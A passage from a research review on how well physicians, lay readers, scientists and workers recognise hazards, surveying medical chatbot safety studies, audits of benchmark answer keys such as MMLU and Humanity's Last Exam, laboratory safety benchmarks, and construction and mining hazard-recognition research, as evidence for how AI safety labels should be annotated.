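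A flag raised by only one physician can still be right. According to Armbruster and colleagues, to see the danger in one kind of answer, a reader had to know that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to cause cancer later. One surgeon may correctly flag such an answer when two others do not think of this. But the counts would be the same if each physician simply had a few personal objections, in which case the patients had little to detect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so I would not put much weight on it alone.

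The patients' ratings did favor the source that physicians flagged less often. Patients gave ChatGPT 4.04 stars for usefulness and the website's specialists 2.98, while physicians flagged ChatGPT's answers 5.7% of the time and the specialists' answers 16.6% of the time. A developer who relied on the patients' ratings would have picked ChatGPT, but would not have learned which of its answers were dangerous.

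### Asking lay readers about accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, came closer to asking lay people the right question. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The team took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians graded each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. The team used these grades to select 30 "high accuracy" and 30 "low accuracy" answers, then added 30 answers by HealthTap doctors.

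Three groups of 100 people, recruited online, took part in one experiment each. Every participant read ten randomly chosen answers. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The second group did not know the source and judged the answers themselves. Trust and willingness to follow the advice are rated from 1 to 5.

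| Second experiment | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rejected only 13% of the answers that physicians had doubts about. They rejected 19% of the doctors' answers, perhaps because these were harder to follow. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for both kinds of AI answer. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* notes that doctors on such forums usually volunteer their time and may not give their best answers.

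A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI said surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". This answer can mislead because it sounds suitably cautious, and a reader who doesn't know the usual cause has no reason to object.

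In the third experiment, the team told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label increased trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. Participants may have sensed some difference in quality, though not enough to reject many of the weaker answers.

"Low accuracy" is a loose category, however. It included even answers with three grades of "maybe" and one of "accurate", and an inaccurate answer need not be harmful. The graders may also have been biased. Six other physicians, who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original graders, who knew the source, rated the AI answers significantly lower. Because different people did the two ratings, knowing the source may not explain the whole gap, but some of the answers that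 lay readers "wrongly" accepted may have been better than the graders thought.

Lay readers did much better in a more recent survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five answers were inaccurate, one for each complaint. The survey asked directly whether the advice was accurate. On average, 58% of participants rejected an inaccurate answer and 14% rejected an accurate one. Across the five inaccurate answers, the share who rejected the answer ranged from 42% to 77%, and the share who accepted it ranged from 11% to 36%.

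Participants had some help, because they could compare each inaccurate answer with two accurate answers to the same complaint. An AI system had written the inaccurate answers on request, and such errors may be cruder than a chatbot's unintended ones. Denecke and Gabarron judged which answers were accurate without a clinician's review. Still, the results suggest that asking people directly about accuracy helps them catch more errors than asking whether an answer is useful. Detection was lowest for chest pain and for headache with disturbed vision, at 42% each, and highest for heartburn. A majority vote would have caught the errors about heartburn, fever and the rash but not the one about chest pain.

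### How often physicians call an answer unsafe

Several teams have had physicians rather than lay readers count the dangerous answers. In late 2024, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 common questions about internal medicine, women's health and children's health (*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, 2025). Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written an answer marked it acceptable or problematic, and tagged it unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient.

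Clinicians judged 5.0% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unsafe, compared with 13.1% for Llama (almost all from Llama 3.1) and 13.5% for GPT-4o. The share of problematic answers, which also includes those with missing information or unclear writing, ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The most common fault was failing to ask the patient something important before answering, and the rarest was poor writing.

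Many of the examples fit the kinds of subtle hazard that come from missing context or missing warnings:

- Several answers recommended water for babies. Water can be fatal for young infants, because it upsets the balance of salts in the blood.
- One answer told a mother with herpes that she could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants.
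- An answer about a swallowed penny did not check that it really was a penny. A button battery looks similar and needs emergency removal.
- An answer about sciatica in pregnancy accepted the patient's own diagnosis and did not mention that back pain can be a sign of preterm labour.

Other hazards were probably easier to see. One chatbot suggested using tweezers to get playdough out of a child's ear, which many parents would hesitate to do. No lay people rated these answers, so the study can't show what share of the unsafe ones a generalist would have missed.

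Only one physician judged each answer, which matters because the physicians in the "Doctor ChatGPT" study agreed so little. Clinicians agreed more in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a 2026 study from Nigeria, where their safety ratings had a Fleiss' kappa between 0.44 and 0.50. They still agreed less on safety than on the other qualities they rated, and the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed even less than these clinicians. A second physician might therefore have found a similar number of unsafe answers, but not the same ones.

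Some reviews report less serious errors. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that the studies it covered generally found no major harmful errors in AI answers, only occasional inaccuracies. But it focused mainly on communication quality, and not all of those studies looked for harm.

### What physicians flag in other physicians' answers

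A figure such as 13% unsafe is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians would flag a colleague's answers as unsafe. Draelos and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but they suspect that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because physicians know the patient and can check the medical record.

In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) collected questions that came up in the daily work of radiation oncologists at European hospitals. Three senior specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, answered 50 of them, and so did OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. The physician who had asked each question then reviewed all four answers without being told who had written them.

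The reviewers marked 8 of the model's 50 answers (16%) as potentially harmful, and 19 of the specialists' 150 (13%). The difference was not statistically significant. The three specialists had 4, 7 and 8 answers flagged, so one of them had as many as the model. Fifty answers is a small sample, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. The blinding was only partial, since reviewers guessed the source correctly about three times out of four, probably because the model wrote longer answers.

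*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) compared experts' and chatbots' answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. Raters marked 9.8% of the experts' answers and about 2.7% (16) of the chatbots' answers as potentially harmful or misleading.

| Study | Model answers marked potentially harmful | Human experts' answers marked potentially harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singhal and colleagues | 5.9% (Med-PaLM) | 5.7% |
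| Armbruster and colleagues | 5.7% | 16.6% |
| Dennstädt and colleagues | 16% | 13% |
| *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* | About 2.7% | 9.8% |

The rows are not comparable because the questions, raters and definitions of harm differ. Within each row, though, raters also flagged some of the experts' answers, and in two of the four studies they flagged the experts' answers far more often than the models'. Some of these flags must reflect hasty writing. The radiation oncology specialists wrote a median of 17 words per answer, and a physician who could examine the patient would presumably do better. The figures are therefore limited evidence about ordinary medical care, but they still matter for safety labelling. If a clinician marks 13% of a model's answers as harmful, a developer can't conclude that the model is more dangerous than a doctor writing under the same conditions.

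### Harm by omission

The largest recent study of the problem is NOHARM, a benchmark that tests whether medical advice recommends something dangerous or leaves out something the patient needs. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built it from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. They altered details to protect patients' privacy and added ten variants of each case.

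For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three physicians agree. If the "Doctor ChatGPT" study had required all three physicians to agree, none of ChatGPT's 100 answers would have counted as harmful.

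The physicians agreed well on this more specific task. For options that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, their three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. That figure doesn't correct for chance, and it leaves out options of uncertain value. Even so, asking "should this patient have this test?" probably gets more consistent answers than asking whether a whole page of advice is harmful.

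Of the 24 main systems tested, the best made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A system that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every model was better than no advice. Tools that search the medical literature before answering did better as a group than general-purpose models.

Press reports from early 2026 give other figures, taken from the first version of the benchmark, which used older models and a different scoring scheme. ICT Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) reports severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, with 76.6% of errors due to omission. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases for GPT-5. Because the models and scoring differ, the change in figures between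 versions doesn't measure progress.

Omissions can escape doctors as well as lay readers. As Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks like a complete one to someone who trusts the source. Their count of omissions may be somewhat too high, though, because the model that graded the answers often treated an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told.

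Harmful recommendations can be just as hard to spot. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead, with drugs to reduce the reaction, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but a lay annotator could easily prefer it because it includes several precautions and lets the patient continue treatment as she wanted.

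*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, also found that models tend to leave things out. Records written by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 1.45 and 1.62 omissions, respectively, compared with 0.68 in physicians' records. The models invented facts about as often as the physicians did.

The newest models seem to miss few emergencies, but they often overstate the urgency of benign cases. Cortico tested late-2026 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 family, on its own benchmark of serious and benign cases. The six best missed between 1.9% and 2.5% of the serious cases and overstated the urgency of 27% to 29% of the benign ones. GPT-5.2, an older model, missed about as many serious cases but overstated the urgency of 40% of the benign ones.

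Clinicians count overreaction as a harm. Overtreatment was among the main reasons for flags in the "Doctor ChatGPT" study, and NOHARM's physicians marked down needless emergency referrals. A lay annotator would probably see "go to the emergency department" as the safe answer nearly every time. Generalist annotators could therefore both pass incomplete advice and reward excessive caution, although none of these studies tested the second possibility.

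### Doctors outside their specialty

Wu and colleagues also tested 101 practising doctors, most of them in internal, family or emergency medicine, on the NOHARM cases. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients. For two patients, the doctor could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For two more, they could also consult GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use anything they liked.

Doctors with access to AI wrote better plans than doctors without it, but their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The chat records show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate step that the doctor then left out. If the doctors had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own, so the doctors and GPT-5.4 were making partly different mistakes.

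The scoring may favour models, because the list of options began with suggestions from eight language models. Writing a plan is also harder than checking one, and a doctor who left out a suggestion may have disagreed with it or thought it too obvious to write down. But the result is still a problem for any developer who plans to hire doctors to label medical answers without regard to specialty. The original cases existed only because a qualified doctor had asked someone who knew more. All 101 doctors were fully qualified too, and many of them missed steps that specialists considered important on questions about blood disorders or kidney disease.

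## Microbiology and chemistry: how narrow expertise is

Laboratory science is probably at least as specialized as medicine. A microbiologist who grows bacteria may never have worked with a virus, and a chemist who designs plastics may know little about storing compressed gas. If a developer hires people with biology or chemistry degrees to label answers about laboratory work, many of those answers may therefore fall outside the annotators' specialties.

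Few studies have directly measured how well scientists label such answers. The evidence is better for the exams that developers use to compare models, because several teams have audited their answer keys. These exams test knowledge rather than safety, so each question should have one correct answer, and nobody has to judge harm. But an answer key, like a set of safety labels, records what somebody believed to be right, and developers then treat it as the truth.

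### The virology questions in MMLU

MMLU (short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and for several years nearly every developer reported a score on it. Its creators collected the questions from free online sources with the help of undergraduate and graduate students. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 people check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, tracing them to their original source where they could. They estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are flawed.

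Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. The answer key was wrong for 33 of them, and another 14 were unclear. In college chemistry, more than 20 questions had errors.

The errors made models look much worse at virology than they were and changed which one ranked first. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all 100 virology questions, placing 16th, but it scored 93% on the questions without errors and tied for first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 60% to 91%, but its rank fell from first to fifth.

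Gema and colleagues suspect that many of the wrong virology answers arose when the creators extracted the questions from their source, usually a textbook, rather than from students' lack of virology knowledge, because many of the affected questions are fairly simple. In chemistry, questions that ran over several lines often came out garbled, with part of the question as the first option and the last option missing. Some chemistry answers contradicted their source for no reason the team could find.

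A virologist would have noticed many of these errors, but so would a generalist with the textbook open, so the virology figure is weak evidence that checkers need special training. It is better evidence that wrong answers in an unfamiliar field don't look wrong. People would probably have noticed errors sooner in questions about everyday life.

Virology was also harder to audit than some other subjects. When three of the checkers judged whether the same questions contained an error, their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 in virology, 0.95 in college chemistry and 1 in formal logic. Specialisation can't fully explain the difference, because agreement was even lower in human sexuality, at 0.64.

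The team also tried language models as auditors. Given passages from a search index, Claude 3 Opus found 84% of the flawed questions, but it wrongly flagged so many others that its F1 score was only 28%. Current models would very likely do better.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Once models scored above 90% on MMLU, developers needed a harder test. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built one called Humanity's Last Exam, which they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a question could go forward only if leading models failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields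 then scored these against a rubric and suggested improvements, but they did not have to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used human experts and its own agents to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers (± 3.7 percentage points) to be incorrect or misleading, based on the published literature.

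The organisers responded with their own review of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to reject a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. So more than a quarter of the questions that one expert would have rejected survived when more people looked at them. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the official answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had not thought of.

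This is probably the best evidence in either audit that expertise is narrow. The reviewers had relevant training, but only one of them knew the fact that settled the matter. It also complicates the idea that developers should trust whichever expert raises an objection, because that expert may know something the others don't or may simply be unaware of a relevant fact.

Both sides had a stake in the outcome. FutureHouse builds research tools and used them to produce its own cleaned-up subset of the exam, while the organisers were defending their benchmark. The organisers argue that some questions rest on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature, and that some critics looked for a perfect answer when the question asked only for the best option. These are fair points, but an answer that nobody else can check is a poor basis for scoring models. Even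 the organisers' figure of 18% is high for questions that named specialists wrote and other graduates reviewed.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, a project by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, using outside experts, language models and in-house reviewers. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation, so a repaired question could have had a correct original answer. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38% had an incorrect answer.

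The uncertain questions may be more revealing than the repaired ones. Even with experts, models and the literature, the team left more than a quarter of the questions unsettled. It tagged each of these with the kind of specialist who might settle it. But some were ambiguous or involved a real dispute between experts, and another specialist might not resolve those either.

After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on questions with a corrected wording or answer, and from 33% to 43% on the full exam. Part of the gain could be circular, because models had helped with the checking. People made the final decisions, but the reviewers may sometimes have been drawn towards answers that models tend to give.

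### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Many of the errors probably got through because questions were included only if leading models failed them. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question looks difficult.

As a made-up example, suppose that only 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key, and that models "failed" all of these. Those 2,800 questions would make up about 22% of the 13,000 that went on to reviewers, so the filter alone would have raised the error rate more than fivefold.

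The same thing can happen with safety labels. A team that wants a difficult test for guard models may keep the items on which existing models disagree with the annotators. Some of these will be subtle hazards that the models missed and others will be annotator errors, and only someone who knows the subject can tell them apart. Such a test needs more expert checking than a random sample would, because the selection has removed many of the items that everybody got right.

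In other respects the exams are an imperfect guide to safety labelling. Their questions are deliberately obscure, while many hazards in ordinary laboratory work appear in standard manuals. But the reviewers knew which claim to verify and could spend five minutes on it, several times as long as the students who relabelled WildGuardMix typically spent on a prompt.

The direction of the errors also matters, because annotators who share a gap in their knowledge keep making the same mistake, whereas a garbled textbook page produces wrong answers more or less at random. A 20% error rate in an exam could therefore do less damage than a much lower rate of missed hazards.

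### Virologists on their own ground

The audits don't separate lack of time from lack of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates them more clearly because it measures what specialists know when they try to answer a question themselves rather than glance over somebody else's answer. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical laboratory problems, including ones that people usually learn to solve from experience, not from textbooks.

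Each virologist in the study answered only questions from their own sub-areas. They could use the internet, but averaged only about 22%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists, even in their own sub-areas.

The low human score partly reflects strict marking. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. A virologist who judged four out of five statements correctly got no credit. The test was also meant to be hard, and the audits of Humanity's Last Exam are a reason to suspect that its answer key may contain errors.

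Even so, these results make it hard to treat "virologist" as a single kind of expert. People who do this badly on questions chosen to suit them would presumably do worse on the rest of virology, and biologists from other fields would presumably do worse still. *GPQA* found that experts scored much higher than highly skilled people from other fields. The virology test has no comparable score for outsiders, so it can't show how quickly knowledge declines with distance from a person's specialty.

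The model's score matters as much as the virologists' to a developer who needs safety labels, because if o3 already knew more about practical virology than most virologists in 2025, hiring a virologist would not necessarily add knowledge the developer lacked. But the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and doesn't ask anyone to recognise a danger. Someone who can't work out why an experiment failed may still know which part of it could hurt a colleague. The two skills are probably related to some extent, but these scores don't show how closely.

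Developers were still using the test in late 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers safety testing of the language model Beam, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The Beam team left out the 172 of 279 questions in its version that had images, so its scores aren't comparable with the 2025 figures. The report also includes a newer test on human pathogens. The human score again comes from experts who each answered a subset matched to their expertise, while a model has to answer everything. The comparison therefore favours the humans, which makes the models' lead in 2025 more impressive.

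### Recognising ordinary laboratory dangers

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to safety labelling. It covers everyday risks in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories, such as faulty equipment, poor ventilation and the wrong gloves. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. In one task, a model lists the hazards in a scenario. In another, it predicts the consequences of a particular unsafe decision.

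The researchers' survey of graduate students at the University of Notre Dame gave them a practical reason to ask. More than 10% of the students regularly used language models to help design experiments, and over 30% had at least moderate trust in the suggestions.

| Task | Best model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.6% |
| Multiple choice with images | GPT-4o | 85.0% |
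| Predicting the consequences of a decision | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% |
| Listing the hazards in a scenario | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% |

Models did much worse when they had to find the hazards themselves. A multiple-choice question already includes the danger, and the consequences task gives a suspicious decision along with the scenario. Annotators get no such hints, so the last row of the table is the most relevant to safety labels.

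In the first version of the paper, which contained only the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored higher than the human participants on a test. The test did not measure whether people or models are better at spotting a hazard unprompted, a task GPT-4o and the other models struggled with.

On average, models covered 70% of the dangers inherent in a set-up, but only 53% of those that arise from operating equipment incorrectly. I would guess people show a similar pattern, since the first kind can be learned from a manual, while the second is more familiar to someone who has watched a beginner use the machine. Zhou and colleagues also found that models tended to focus on one dramatic risk and neglect others. In one example, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned fire but left out burns and harmful vapours.

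GPT-4o-mini ranked first because it wrote longer lists of hazards. The score rises with each expected hazard a model mentions, much as recall does. When the researchers fixed the number of hazards a model could name, the larger GPT-4o scored higher.

When Zhou and colleagues gave models relevant passages from safety documents, most of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became less accurate. The passages were correct but general, and the researchers suspect that they distracted the models from the details that mattered in each case. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, highlights this result and warns against relying on document search as a safeguard. A generalist with a search engine could have the same difficulty, because a page of sound advice about laboratory safety doesn't show which part of it an answer has violated. People may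 be better than these models at ignoring irrelevant material, but the study didn't test this.

Training a small model, Llama 3 8B, on part of the hazard-listing data worked better. It almost matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on the rest of the data. This suggests that a modest amount of expert-checked material can teach a model a lot about ordinary hazards, at least when the test resembles the training data.

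*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2026, but the models in it date from early 2025 or before. The finding that no model exceeded 70% at listing hazards may therefore not hold for current systems. The difference between recognising a hazard and finding one may well persist in newer models.

### Who labels the science benchmarks

Scientific safety benchmarks can get their labels from specialists, students, official lists or other models. Most combine these sources, which is easy to miss in a summary.

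Specialists had the largest role in *LabSafety Bench*. They chose the source documents and approved the instructions, GPT-4o drafted questions and scenarios, and at least two experts reviewed each question. The main panel's five members had three to eight years of research experience, in fields ranging from microbiology to quantum physics. A panel this small can't always have included someone who used the technique a question was about. This matters less here than it would elsewhere because the reviewers could compare each question with an official manual.

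Han, Tang and colleagues (2024) relied on lists instead of people for *ChemSafetyBench*. They collected about 1,700 chemicals, most from government regulations and an international treaty, and looked up their properties in professional databases. Students from related fields and GPT-4 wrote question templates, which the team filled with the chemicals' names to make more than 30,000 test items. For the open-ended task, GPT-4o extracted the chemical names from a model's answer, a separate tool looked up their official hazard classes, and GPT-4o used the results to score the answer's safety.

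Looking up a substance's official hazard class is a reasonable substitute for an expert's memory. The class is more reliable than a tired annotator, and looking it up takes no special training. But a safety label applies to a whole answer, and a substance's hazard class can't show whether the answer describes a dangerous combination or omits a warning. Han and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to judge such things. *SoSBench*, which covers six scientific fields, also starts from regulations, so it probably has some of the same strengths and gaps.

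*SciHazard* used models for most of its labelling. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each rated how dangerous a question was, and the majority rating set its severity label. Human experts decided the label only when the models tied or refused. The paper's three expert annotators were doctoral candidates, who covered 173 of the 3,000 questions. Their scores served to check the automatic grading of answers. The annotators agreed far better when they scored separate aspects of harm than when they gave one overall score.

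| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Where the reference labels came from | Who graded open-ended answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists | Virologists | Not needed |
| *LabSafety Bench* | GPT-4o, under experts' direction | GPT-4o and experts, with expert review | A language model |
| *ChemSafetyBench* | Students and GPT-4 | Regulations and chemical databases | GPT-4o with a hazard database |
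| *SciHazard* | Language models, using regulations and incident reports | A vote of three models, with experts for ties and refusals | Language models, checked against three doctoral candidates |

Comparison tables in papers tend to reduce expert involvement to a tick or a cross. The table in *SciHazard* gives its own benchmark a tick for expert labels and most rivals a cross. One of those rivals is the multiple-choice test WMDP, which the same paper describes as "expert-curated". Both statements could be defended, since writing a question and labelling its severity are different jobs. A developer choosing between benchmarks would still do better to ask what the experts did, how many items they saw and whether those items fell within their own fields.

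None of these benchmarks compares how specialists and generalists label the same answers for harm. The medical studies came close. In microbiology and chemistry, the evidence for narrow expertise consists of exam scores and disagreements about answer keys. This is decent evidence that scientists know little outside their specialties, but it doesn't show how much specialist knowledge they need to recognize a dangerous answer.

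Researchers could test this directly, without sensitive material, by having chemists, microbiologists and crowd workers all label the same model answers to the everyday scenarios in *LabSafety Bench*, once at the speed of paid annotation and again with more time. If microbiologists caught no more of the chemical hazards than crowd workers did, developers would have to match annotators to topics much more closely than they could by requiring a science degree. If microbiologists caught nearly as many as the chemists, general familiarity with laboratories would be enough for most of the labeling.

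## Engineering: who recognises hazards in plans, sites and code

Researchers have published very little about engineers labelling AI answers for safety or checking hazard analyses written by language models. But for decades, researchers have shown the same workplace to people with different training and counted the hazards each person finds, a comparison missing from the science benchmarks. Most of these studies concern construction sites and mines. Participants look at pictures or plans instead of a chatbot's answer, but like annotators, they have to notice dangers that nobody has pointed out.

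### Four groups at one mine

In *Recognizing Mine Site Hazards*, Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues (2018) at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had 49 people look for hazards in panoramic photographs of a surface limestone mine. The researchers had staged or edited in 101 hazards, such as a misused ladder, a blocked fire extinguisher and an uncovered hole in the floor. In a laboratory, they projected the photographs onto a screen that surrounded the participant, who had up to two minutes per photograph to press a button for each hazard. Eye-tracking glasses showed which object the participant meant.

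| Group | People | Average years in mining | Hazards found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety professionals | 12 | 20.3 | 61% |
| Experienced miners | 11 | 13.8 | 56% |
| Inexperienced miners | 12 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Students | 14 | 0.7 | 47% |

The groups ranked as expected, but only the difference between safety professionals and students was statistically significant. The best individual found 78% of the hazards, well short of the 90% that earlier research had used as the standard for mastery. The students were on mining-related courses, so a crowd worker who had never seen a quarry might do worse. The scores count only hits, so participants were not penalised for pressing the button for harmless things.

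A gap of 14 percentage points is small enough that the number of annotators could matter more than their training. Suppose each person notices any given hazard at their group's average rate, independently of the others. A majority vote of three safety professionals would then catch 66% of the hazards, and a vote of three students 46%. If one person's flag were enough, three students would catch 85%, compared with 61% for one professional. But these estimates assume that every hazard is equally easy to notice, which is far from true for some kinds of danger.

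### Years of experience

Perlman, Sacks and Barak (2014), in *Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction*, asked 61 people to identify the hazards in a typical building project. Some studied photographs and construction documents, while others toured a virtual site and correctly identified more hazards. Safety directors did better than civil engineering students and superintendents, who run building sites from day to day. The researchers had expected the superintendents to find the most hazards. The directors and superintendents had worked for a similar number of years, and across the study, neither work experience nor hours of safety training appeared to correlate with skill at identifying hazards.

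Experience seems to make people faster and more confident without necessarily making them more accurate. Dzeng, Lin and Fang found this in *Using eye-tracker to compare search patterns between experienced and novice workers* (2016), where experienced workers and novices searched a digital building site for hazards such as falls, collapses and electric shocks. The experienced workers were no more accurate, even on the less obvious hazards. A developer who picked annotators for speed and confidence would therefore choose the experienced workers, but their labels would be no better than the novices'.

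Experience does help in some settings. In Bahn's 2013 study of an underground mine, *Workplace hazard identification and management*, the least experienced team could name no more than four obvious hazards and three hidden ones in its work areas. But another team, whose members averaged 12 years of underground work, could not suggest any way to control the emerging hazards on its list. Recognising a danger and knowing what to do about it are partly separate skills, and an annotator needs both to judge whether a chatbot's precautions are adequate.

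Safety directors may do better because they look for hazards all day. Superintendents also manage schedules and budgets, and they can walk past the same loose cable for years without learning that it is a hazard, because no accident happens. This would fit Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition improves only with practice and feedback on the specific task.

Eiter and Bellanca, in *Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training* (2020), reanalysed the data from the limestone mine and also concluded that safety-specific experience matters. In one of their models, a safety professional's odds of spotting a hazard are about nine times a student's, with a plausible range from 3 to 26. The average scores imply a ratio of less than two, so the larger figure probably depends on how the model handles attitudes to risk. Participants trained on particular hazards did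 not score significantly better than the rest, though with only 49 people the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Falls and fumes

Construction workers are much better at noticing some kinds of hazard than others. For *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (2020), Uddin, Albert and colleagues recruited 287 workers who averaged 13 years in the industry and came from 57 US workplaces. Each worker looked at two of 16 photographs of real sites and reported every hazard they could find. The researchers sorted the hazards by the source of energy that could hurt someone.

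| Source of danger | Hazards in the photographs | Average share of workers who noticed each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity | 46 | Just over 60% |
| Electricity | 9 | 44% |
| Motion | 27 | About 42% |
| Temperature | 10 | About 42% |
| Pressure | 5 | About 15% |
| Chemicals | 13 | About 8% |
| Radiation | 5 | About 5% |

Adding annotators is a poor way to catch the hazards at the bottom of this table. If three workers each have a 60% chance of noticing a gravity hazard, independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one will notice it. For a chemical hazard that 8% of workers notice, the chance is 22% with three workers and 57% with ten. The figures for pressure and radiation are based on five hazards each, so they are less certain than the figure for gravity.

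The workers may have noticed some of the dust and fumes without thinking them worth reporting, because the harm can take years to appear. They were also judged against an answer key that seventeen safety professionals, with more than 300 years of combined experience, had compiled by examining the photographs with a list of energy sources. The workers had no list and worked alone. Some of what they missed therefore reflects the advantage of a group with a list over an individual without one, and a single safety professional might have missed some of it too.

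Training may also explain part of the pattern. Safety courses in the US construction industry concentrate on the four leading causes of death: falls, electrocution, being struck by something, and being caught in or between objects. In *Focus on the fatal-four* (2020), Albert, Pandit and Patil analysed responses to the same photographs, again from 287 workers at 57 workplaces. The workers recognised about 57% of the hazards in those four categories and 18% of the rest.

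The courses may not explain the difference, because an unguarded edge is easier to see than a carcinogen regardless of training. But if the courses did direct workers' attention, annotation guidelines could do the same. An annotator given a list of four families of harm, like the one in WildGuard's instructions, may get better at finding those four and worse at noticing anything else. Uddin and colleagues mention a similar worry that safety checklists can produce tunnel vision and a false sense of security.

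### What three hours of training can fix

People can miss a hazard because they don't know it is dangerous or because they stopped looking too soon. In *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals* (2020), Albert, Jeelani and Han tried to separate these reasons. They gave each of 45 graduate students in construction management four photographs from a set of 16. The students found 38% of the hazards.

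The researchers then taught the students to search systematically, using a list of ten energy sources. They told the students which hazards they had missed and showed them eye-tracking recordings of common mistakes, such as staring at the main task and ignoring everything around it. For each missed hazard, the students chose one or more reasons from a list of 13. Later in the same three-hour session, the students found 58.5% of the hazards in four new photographs.

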